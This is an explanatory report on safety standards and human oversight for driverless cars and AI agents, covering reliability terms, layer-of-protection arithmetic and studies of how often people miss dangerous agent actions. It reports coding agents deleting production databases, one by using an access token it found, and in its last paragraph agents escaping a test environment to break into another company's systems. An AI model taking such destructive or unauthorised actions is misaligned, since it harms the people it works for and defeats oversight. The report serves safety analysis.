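# Safety and reliability standards for autonomous AI systems with reduced human oversight

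## What a safety standard is, and what changes when no one is watching

A safety standard for an autonomous system specifies how the system must behave and what evidence its developer must produce before people rely on it. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Railways, aircraft, cars and process plants have had safety standards for decades, and many of those standards are written for systems with a driver, pilot or operator who can step in when the automation goes wrong. AI systems now carry passengers in cars with no driver and work through long office tasks without anyone reading each step. The system itself must then provide the protection that the person used to provide.

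A taxi driver steers and brakes, but also notices when a cyclist ahead is wobbling, judges whether the cyclist will swerve into the lane, and slows down before that happens. If the taxi clips the cyclist anyway, the driver stops and calls for help. A driverless taxi has to do all of this itself, and anything it fails to do is left undone.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Suppose a company lets one change its records. A clerk who checked the agent's work would notice an invoice ten times larger than usual, find out whether it was a mistake or a real large order, and, if it was a mistake, hold the payment and correct the entry. The clerk often has days to do this, compared with the taxi driver's second or two, because a backup can restore the original record if nobody has acted on the wrong one yet.

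In both jobs the person notices an error, judges it, stops it and repairs the damage. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, divides the work more finely. It separates suspecting a possible error from discovering an actual one, and control from correction. Control keeps an error from doing more harm, while correction changes the system so that the same error does not come back. A passenger who presses a stop button in a driverless taxi controls the error but does not correct it. In this vocabulary, human oversight is a person's ability to notice a system's error and to prevent, stop or undo it in time.

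### Faults, failures and risk

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from the behaviour that people specified or expected of a system. A fault is the cause, such as a broken part or a design mistake. The fault leads to the failure by producing an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. Suppose the company writes its dates month first and the agent's software reads them day first. That mismatch is the fault. The agent then stores a due date of 4 March as 3 April, which is the error, and pays the supplier a month late, which is the failure.

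Some failures do little damage. Bloomfield and Rushby class a train that fails by coming to a halt as a safe failure, unlike one that crashes. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a taxi moving at speed with a pedestrian missing from its map of the street. Harm includes injury and death, but Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues for counting financial losses and lost information as well. We need that wider definition to cover failures of the records agent, which cannot directly injure anyone.

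Severity is how bad the harm from a hazard would be if it occurred. Risk combines severity with frequency, usually by multiplying them:

risk = severity × frequency

Suppose the agent garbles one record in every 10,000 changes, and each costs £50 to fix. The risk is half a penny per change. Suppose it also wipes a whole table once in every 10 million changes, at a cost of £500,000. That risk is five pence per change, ten times larger, although most companies would never see a table wiped during a trial.

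If the severity of a failure is fixed, we can limit the risk only by limiting how often the failure happens. Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean justifying a claim about that frequency, for example that a system will fail dangerously no more than once in a million demands.

In these terms, the clerk who catches the wrong due date before the payment run keeps an error from becoming a failure. The fault remains, because the software still misreads dates. Without the clerk, the fault would produce errors just as often, but more of them would become failures unless another part of the system caught them.

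Leveson points out that a system can fail only relative to behaviour that someone has specified or assumed. This creates a difficulty peculiar to AI because, as Adelard observes, requirements for AI components are typically high-level, so there is often no clear definition of failure. If a manager asks an agent to tidy the supplier list and it merges two firms with the same name, most people would call that a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby's definition allows for this because it covers behaviour that people expected but didn't write down. However, a tester cannot easily check a system against unwritten expectations.

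### Reliability and safety

Reliability means doing the task consistently. Leveson defines it as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety means not causing harm. Leveson defines it as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. These are different properties, because a machine that never fails to meet its requirements can still hurt someone.

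A reliable system can still be unsafe, as in Leveson's example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Software can also be safe when it is unreliable. In *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list imagined a program that does its job only 80 times out of 100 but never harms anything when it fails.

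Safety and reliability can also conflict. A driverless taxi that pulled over whenever it rained would strand many passengers but probably injure few. Leveson describes the general choice, when trouble starts, between retreating to a safe state and continuing towards the goal at a higher risk of an accident. A human driver can make that choice on the spot, but the developer of a driverless taxi has to make much of it beforehand.

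Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers of dependable systems treat safety as one property among several, alongside reliability and security, whereas AI researchers tend to use the word for whatever property they require of a system. The narrower engineering sense is more useful here because it lets us ask whether a very capable and consistent agent is also safe.

### Where the person stands

Autonomy has no agreed definition. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, deliberately left the term undefined in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* to avoid a debate it considered uninformative. Safety depends on the person's position relative to the system's actions, and there are three main positions.

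- **Approving each action.** The agent proposes a change to a record and nothing happens until a clerk accepts it. Engineers often call this a human in the loop. The system is not yet autonomous in the sense used here.
- **Watching and able to intervene.** The agent makes the change itself while a clerk follows along and can veto or halt it. The usual name is a human on the loop.
- **Absent.** The agent works through the night and nobody looks until morning, if then.

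Adelard grades AI systems in a similar way, from those that only inform or advise an operator, through those with limited control, to those with full autonomy. It puts AI agents and vehicles that plan their own routes in the last group. For highly autonomous systems, it notes, oversight may shrink to reading logs, studying trends and carrying out periodic audits. These reviews usually come too late to stop an accident, though they may help prevent the next one. A single system can also operate at more than one level. For example, a company might let its agent correct addresses on its own but require a signature for every payment.

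The car industry uses a finer scale, which has become the common reference for automation on the road. It comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The table gives the scale's six levels and the division of work at each, largely following *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

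| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Helps with steering or with speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Helps with steering and speed together | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives | Takes over when the system requests it |
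| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within a limited area or set of conditions | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

None of the levels has a person approving each action, because a car acts too quickly for that. The sharpest break comes between Levels 2 and 3. One of the people behind the scale told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the drafters wanted "a very bright line" there, and that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", because at Level 2 and below the person is driving, however much the car helps.

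The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters just as much for safety. According to the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, the car may ask a person to drive at both levels. The person must respond at Level 3 to keep the journey safe, whereas at Level 4 a response is needed only to reach the destination, and there may be no one who can drive. A Level 4 system therefore has to bring itself to safety when something breaks or when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. The driverless taxi in the running example is a Level 4 system. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) puts the cars of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, at the same level.

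A level describes the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one street and Level 0 on the next. It also describes the role the designers gave the person, which may differ from what the person does. Under the ISO/SAE definitions, a person who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge and killed 193 people, shows how human oversight can exist in a ship's procedures but be missing in practice. Normally, one crew member closed the bow doors and the first officer stayed on deck to make sure they were closed. On that day, Leveson recounts, the crew member was asleep in his cabin and the first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors, and no indicator light showed their position.

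### Standards, regulations and guidelines

Three kinds of document govern work of this sort, and their titles are a poor guide to their force.

A standard is usually a technical specification that experts have agreed on. It may define terms, as the ISO/SAE levels do, or set requirements for a product and for how its makers develop and test it. Many safety standards also assign each safety function an integrity level, which determines how strict the requirements for that function are. Technical committees drawn from national member bodies write ISO's standards. SAE relies on more than 9,000 volunteer engineers and other specialists, who take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Nobody has to follow the resulting standards, and the ISO/SAE document describes its use as "entirely voluntary".

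A regulation is law issued by a legislature, ministry or agency, and a company that ignores it can face penalties or lose access to the market. International bodies write regulations too. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving was formally approved in June 2026.

An assurance guideline is advice on how to show that a system is safe. The Safety Critical Systems Club's document is one, written by a working group of the club to supplement existing standards. It lists objectives for a developer to meet, with example methods for each. The developer may use other methods, but should produce evidence for each objective or argue why a light treatment is enough. That evidence can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

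A voluntary standard becomes binding when someone with authority over the developer adopts it, for example when a customer writes it into a contract or a government writes it into law. Governments also issue standards that are binding from the start. According to NHTSA, carmakers in the United States must comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they test and certify their own vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation records that one of these standards made electronic stability control compulsory on all new light vehicles from the 2011 model year.

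*Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (China Daily, 2026) reports that a mandatory Chinese national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027. Manufacturers will have to run simulations, field tests and road tests during development, and Level 3 cars must be able to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. In the US, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is looser. It offers 12 safety design elements for companies to consider and lets them choose how to address each one.

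### Meeting the requirement, and having the right one

Whatever its legal force, a standard can only be as good as the requirements that come out of it. Engineers therefore check both whether a system meets its requirements (verification) and whether those requirements were right for the job (validation).

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how a system can pass the first check and fail the second. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as was normal. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as a sign that the craft had landed, so they wrote the software to respond by shutting down the descent engines. The engines shut down too early and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson stresses that the legs and the software both performed as specified. Verifying the software against its requirement would not have revealed the mistake,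 because the mistake was in the requirement.

The same mistake is easy to make with the records agent. Suppose its instructions are to delete the file of every customer who has been inactive for seven years. It follows them exactly, and deletes files that the company must keep because of a lawsuit. A clerk with the same instructions would probably have stopped at the first file marked for the court and asked. Adelard expects many such cases in fully autonomous systems, where requirements tend to be broad goals that any human reader would understand but whose wording does not rule out unintended behaviour. A person on the job corrects bad requirements as well as bad behaviour, often without anyone recording the correction. Developers who remove the person may therefore not know everything they have to replace.

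That leaves three questions for both the taxi and the agent. What should a standard require of a system that has to provide its own protection? How does the severity of a failure change as people go from approving the system's actions, to watching, to being absent? And how much of the system's safety can anyone verify before it goes into use?

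## How much protection human oversight provides

Anyone who removes a person from a system needs to know how much protection that person provided. Engineers rate a valve or a sensor by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protective measure fails when needed, and they can rate a person the same way. If a clerk lets through one in four of the harmful changes an AI agent makes to records, the clerk's PFD is 0.25.

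A person counts as a protective measure only if they can see the error, have enough time to react, and have the authority and means to stop or undo the action. Their information also has to come from somewhere other than the system that has failed.

Human oversight provides less protection when the person lacks the time, information or controls to intervene. A passenger in a driverless taxi may spot a cyclist whom the taxi has not detected, but has only a second or two to act and no brake pedal. A clerk who checks the records agent's work by reading the agent's own summary has plenty of time, but an agent that misread an invoice will probably repeat the mistake in its summary. Pilots cannot easily recognise the failure of a system that nobody has told them about, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on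 AI agents, warns against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

### Layer of protection analysis

Refineries and chemical plants have an established method for putting a number on an operator. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) begins with an initiating event, such as a valve that sticks and lets pressure build up in a vessel. The analyst estimates how often this happens and multiplies by the PFD of each measure that could still prevent the accident:

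accident frequency = initiating events per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

If the result is above the frequency the company tolerates, the plant needs another layer or a better one. Analysts usually assign a PFD of 0.1 to an operator's response to an alarm, which means they expect the operator to respond correctly at least nine times out of ten.

Another layer is often an automatic safety function, for example a pressure sensor wired to a valve that cuts off the feed. Its safety integrity level (SIL) fixes how rarely it may fail. These are the bands in IEC 61508, the general international standard for such functions, for a function that has to act no more than about once a year:

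| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. A relief device that vents the excess pressure fails 1 time in 100, so without further protection the vessel would rupture 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year. The company tolerates one rupture in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. The remaining protection may therefore fail at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002 of the time, or 1 time in 500.

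If an operator with a PFD of 0.1 provides part of that protection, the automatic function can have a PFD of up to 0.002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.02, which falls in SIL 1. Without the operator, the function has to achieve 0.002 alone, which falls in SIL 2. Removing the operator makes the requirement ten times stricter, although the vessel has not changed.

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. If the operator's alarm and the automatic function share a pressure sensor, one dead sensor disables both. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, applies a standard bound to such cases. In the worst case, two layers fail together as often as the more reliable one fails alone. In the example, the operator and the function could both fail 2 times in 100 instead of 2 times in 1,000, and the vessel could rupture once in 10,000 years.

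### What an operator has to do to earn the credit

Plants are supposed to meet certain conditions before using the figure of 0.1. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out these conditions (an IPL is an independent protection layer). The analyst gives no credit for an operator fixing a problem that the operator's own mistake caused, because the tiredness or confusion behind the mistake may still be there. The analyst also gives no credit for an alarm that appears on the plant's ordinary control system if that system has already been counted as a layer.

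The operator also has to notice the alarm, decide what to do and finish doing it before the point of no return. Bridges and colleagues usually want the time allowed for this to be at most half the time the process takes to reach the accident, but more than 5 minutes for work in the control room and more than 10 minutes for work out in the plant.

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst may assume a 0.1 probability that the operator fails to respond correctly, without further calculation, only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, can respond without involving other people, and gets feedback on whether the response is working. If the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault, the analyst can't count the response as protection. This would exclude much of the oversight of AI agents, because their errors are often ones that nobody has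 written a procedure for.

The plant then has to show that its operators perform as claimed, preferably with drills. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 different alarms. Every operator responded correctly and in time, taking between 2 and 7 minutes on average against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. But the tester handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills did not measure whether the operator would have noticed it. No alarm had more than 12 drills, and Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 successes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1. The drills reach that number only when pooled across alarms, which the three sites consider reasonable because their operators handled the different alarms equally well.

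Even a well-run plant rarely claims more than one credit of 0.1 for human response to an alarm. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a Dow Chemical tool that tests whether that credit is justified, and treats a second credit as outside the tool's scope.

### Watching and taking over

Drivers who retake control from an automated car have much less time than the plant operator, who has an alarm and several minutes. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulator on a motorway at 70 miles an hour and asked them to retake control in non-emergency conditions. This took about 2 to 26 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and about 3 to 21 seconds when they were busy with another task. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

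Car safety standards grade drivers' ability to avoid harm by reacting in time, which they call controllability. Drivers respond faster when the danger is obvious. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, puts the average time to take back control at just under three seconds. An average is a poor basis for a safety requirement because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. A hand on the wheel also doesn't show that the driver has understood the traffic.

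People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a dial in small steps, and asked them to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

In the error model that Bridges and colleagues use for plant operators, an operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise good conditions, has a PFD of about 0.022. A boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies the error rate by five, to about 0.11, which is too high for the operator to qualify for the credit.

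When automation is usually right, people also tend to accept its output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation." Bainbridge argued that handing routine work to a machine leaves people to supervise it without the experience they need to step in.

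### What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so users seem to look harder at a plan than at a single command. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

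Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31, the prompt was unclear about what the command would do.

Approval rates do not measure how many dangerous actions people catch. To find out, researchers have to plant dangerous actions, and four groups did so in 2026.

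Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this result while arguing for the automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users.

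Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the visible tests did not reveal. The programmers rated their confidence for 43 of the defects they failed to fix, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

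Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first wrote standing rules for whole categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the first group. Some of these actions were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approving one was not always a dangerous mistake.

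*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind of error that is harder to spot. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. These ranged from a screen that described only the next action to one that repeated the user's original instruction and stated what the action would do, given all the earlier steps.

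| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 86% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in an agent's code | 61% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest screen | 20 volunteers | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 55% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 34 people from outside the software industry | Actions beyond the assigned task | 40% |
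| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 20 volunteers | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 24% |

We cannot rank the groups from this table because the tasks and the share of bad actions both differed. The difference in share probably matters a good deal. Reviewers who see an unsafe request half the time have reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary work. Even so, no group came near the plant operator's failure rate of 1 in 10.

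### "A human is in the loop, so the system is safe enough"

Companies lean heavily on human review of agents. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The argument that this makes a system safe enough has four premises:

1. A person sees the system's actions and can step in.
2. The person recognises a dangerous action when one comes up.
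3. The person then stops or undoes it before it does harm.
4. The harm that still gets through is tolerable.

A company can usually prove that it has appointed a reviewer, but it much less often has evidence that the reviewer recognises dangerous actions. Critics focus on this gap. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They argue that current agents make oversight harder because their designs give the overseer little help and long use of automation erodes the skills it requires.

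If the operator in the plant example missed 86% of dangerous events, as Anthropic's testers did, but the company had chosen the SIL 1 function on the assumption that the operator would miss only 10%, the vessel would rupture 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.86 × 0.02 = 0.000086 times a year. That is nearly nine times the tolerable frequency, but the company's records would show that the plant met its target.

Defenders of oversight can reply that these results come from badly designed oversight, and that people do better with better tools and practice. The plant drills support this, as does the comparison of screens by Hossain and colleagues, in which unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24%. Most of that fall came from giving reviewers more information. Spelling out the consequence accounted for about 8 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with it having no effect.

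Better review also has drawbacks. With the fullest screen, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and reviewers approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. A company whose agent makes thousands of changes a day could not review each one this way, but it could review the few that matter most. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly warns that the automated check it describes does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

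The reply therefore holds only for some kinds of oversight. A person can provide real protection when decisions are few and clearly signalled, and when that person has time to act and has rehearsed the response. The evidence gives very little reason to rely on someone who clicks through a stream of routine approvals.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people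 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties resemble the conditions for crediting a plant operator, except that Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. A provider could supply a stop button, training and a warning about automation bias without learning how often overseers press the button when they should.

Under the original Act, these rules would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It would cover the records agent only if the agent did one of the listed jobs, such as screening job applicants. It would not cover the driverless taxi, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval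 rules.

### Crediting only what someone has measured

In *R-BED* (November 2026), Srivastava proposes a stricter rule, that a safety argument should give human oversight no credit until someone has measured it by planting errors in the reviewer's normal work, at a realistic workload. The test should record how many planted errors the reviewer catches, how often they block something harmless, and how quickly they act. If the reviewer has no power to block or reverse the action, the claim of oversight fails outright. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the team that builds or runs the system may not evaluate its own reviewers.

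Srivastava splits the reviewer's success into the chance of detecting a failure, the chance of then acting in time, and the chance that the action contains the damage:

probability that oversight works = detect × act in time × contain

Suppose the clerk notices 80% of the agent's bad changes, acts before the payment run on 90% of those, and fully repairs 95% of the ones caught in time. Oversight works 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 68% of the time, for a PFD of about 0.32. To reach a PFD of 0.1, the clerk would have to succeed about 97% of the time at every step. The formula also overstates the protection provided by a clerk who mostly catches harmless mistakes, because it assumes that missed errors are no more dangerous than the rest.

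Srivastava, an independent researcher, states that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice. Its rule on planted errors would also require a long test. To support a PFD below 0.1 with 95% confidence, a clerk would have to catch and contain 29 planted errors without a miss. With one planted error in every 500 changes, the clerk would have to review 14,500 changes. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but also keep the clerk more alert than on an ordinary day.

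## How the consequences of a failure grow as oversight falls

A clerk's probability of failure on demand does not measure how much damage each miss causes, which depends largely on how long the system carries on before someone stops it. Overlooking one wrong invoice counts as one failure, and so does going home while the agent alters thousands of invoices, but the second does the company more harm.

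### Three things called severity

The word "severity" often covers three quantities, and removing a person doesn't affect them all in the same way.

Strictly, severity is the harm done by one event. A taxi that hits a cyclist at 30 miles an hour causes much the same injuries with or without a driver. People also call a fault severe when it is likely to cause harm, and that likelihood rises when nobody is there to catch the error. Severity can also mean the total loss before someone stops the system, which can grow much larger even if no single event gets worse.

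A company might call an agent's mistake trivial because one wrong record costs £50 to fix, and forget that the agent could make 30,000 such mistakes overnight, at a cost of £1.5 million. It might also underrate a dangerous fault by assuming that someone will step in, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### A simple model of loss

A rough formula keeps the three apart:

expected loss per fault = chance that nobody intercepts it × rate of damage × time until someone stops it + whatever nobody can undo

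Suppose a fault makes the records agent corrupt 50 records a minute, all of them repairable. This number and the ones that follow are invented.

A faulty agent that can corrupt 50 records a minute does more damage as oversight falls. If a reviewer must approve each change, catches 90% of the wrong ones and shuts the agent down at the first catch, there is a 10% chance that at least one bad record gets through, a 1% chance that at least two do, and so on, for an average of about 0.1. If a clerk only watches and takes 10 minutes to react, the agent corrupts 500 records. If nobody looks for 10 hours, it corrupts 30,000.

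A company that wants to keep its expected loss constant has to make the fault rarer by the same factor:

| Oversight | Records corrupted per fault | How often the fault may occur for the same expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves each change | 0.1 | Once a day |
| Watcher reacts in 10 minutes | 500 | Once in 14 years |
| Nobody looks for 10 hours | 30,000 | Once in 820 years |

If a person watches the system instead of approving its actions, faults must be 5,000 times rarer. If no one watches it, they must be another 60 times rarer. The first increase is larger because a reviewer acts before the damage, whereas a watcher acts after it has begun.

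The table overstates the reviewer's effectiveness because it assumes that each wrong record gives a new chance to catch the fault. A reviewer might instead recognise nine kinds of fault in ten and always miss the tenth, perhaps because the wrong dates look plausible. At four approvals a minute for 10 hours, the reviewer would approve 2,400 bad records from a fault of that tenth kind. The average across all ten kinds would then be 240 bad records per fault, instead of 0.1.

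This estimate also assumes that the watcher notices every fault. If the watcher misses one in ten and the agent then runs until morning, the expected loss per fault is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 30,000 = 3,450 records, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the missed faults. Halving the reaction time from 10 minutes to 5 would cut the expected loss by only about 7%, whereas halving the share of missed faults would cut it by 43%. A company in this position should spend money on alarms that are hard to miss before it spends any on faster reactions.

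### Damage that nobody can undo

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the founder's account that a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, removed the database and the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. Railway's system treated the request like any other with a valid token.

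When a single action does all the damage, it hardly matters how fast the system acts or how long it runs before someone intervenes. A person monitoring the system who reacts in 10 minutes is too late to prevent the damage. Only requiring someone to approve the action beforehand, or having a way to reverse it, can help.

Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. According to a Railway statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, a deletion made through the interface that programs use took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The change gives a person two days to prevent the loss instead of nine seconds, though it does not make agents more reliable.

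Railway recovered PocketOS's data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared. Other victims may not get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

### Errors that feed later errors

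The formula assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate. This assumption can fail for an agent that works over many steps, because the agent treats the result of one step as a fact in the next.

Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used a coding agent to update a website from a new laptop. A small mistake in the laptop's setup led the automation to confuse real systems with duplicates it could safely delete. It then erased the live site, including a database holding years of course data. Such errors are hard to spot from the last action alone, because deleting the systems would have been sensible if they had been duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data, and *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) gives a first-hand account.

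Errors of this kind can also multiply. Suppose the agent enters one wrong supplier code and then copies from existing records when it creates new ones, so that the number of wrong codes doubles every hour. After 10 hours there are about 1,000, and after 20 hours there would be about a million, if the company had that many records. If the agent made errors at a steady rate instead, 20 hours would produce only twice as many as 10. Checking twice as often therefore helps much more when errors spread.

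### One fault in many copies

A company that runs 20 copies of the faulty agent loses 1,000 records a minute instead of 50. Running multiple copies also changes the pattern of failure.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 driverless taxis, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on any given day. If the taxis fail independently, as human drivers mostly do, about one stops each day, and more than five stop on only about one day in 1,700. If all the failures come from one shared software fault, all 1,000 taxis stop together about once every 1,000 days on average. The long-run average is one stopped taxi a day in both cases, but a city can work round one a day much more easily than a thousand at once, especially if ambulances have to use the same streets.

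A trial with a few vehicles reveals little about the risk that shared software will cause many to fail at once. Such a failure would also overwhelm a remote support team that is only large enough to help the taxis that get into trouble on an ordinary day. Shared software has an advantage over human drivers because a correct fix can reach every copy at once, but an incorrect fix can spread just as widely.

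### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, described the failure in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

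Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the market. A few days earlier, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers had missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function had counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, which no longer stopped when an order was full.

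When the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average while the router ran. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have kept it to around $50 million.

People were monitoring Knight's system. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their screen did not show the firm's limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. They had no written procedure for such an incident. In about the last hour and a half before the opening, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the problem. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

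Then the technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This exposed the old function there too, and the fault spread from one server to all eight. In the formula's terms, the team was trying to shorten the time until the fault stopped but increased the rate of damage.

Knight fits the model in one respect, because a modest error became ruinous through the system's speed and the time it ran. But it also shows that having people on duty isn't enough to keep the "time until someone stops it" short. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no control that compared the orders leaving it with those coming in. Such a comparison would have shown 212 orders coming in and millions going out.

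### Eleven days

Knight's staff saw trouble as soon as trading began. In July 2026, OpenAI took far longer to notice that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

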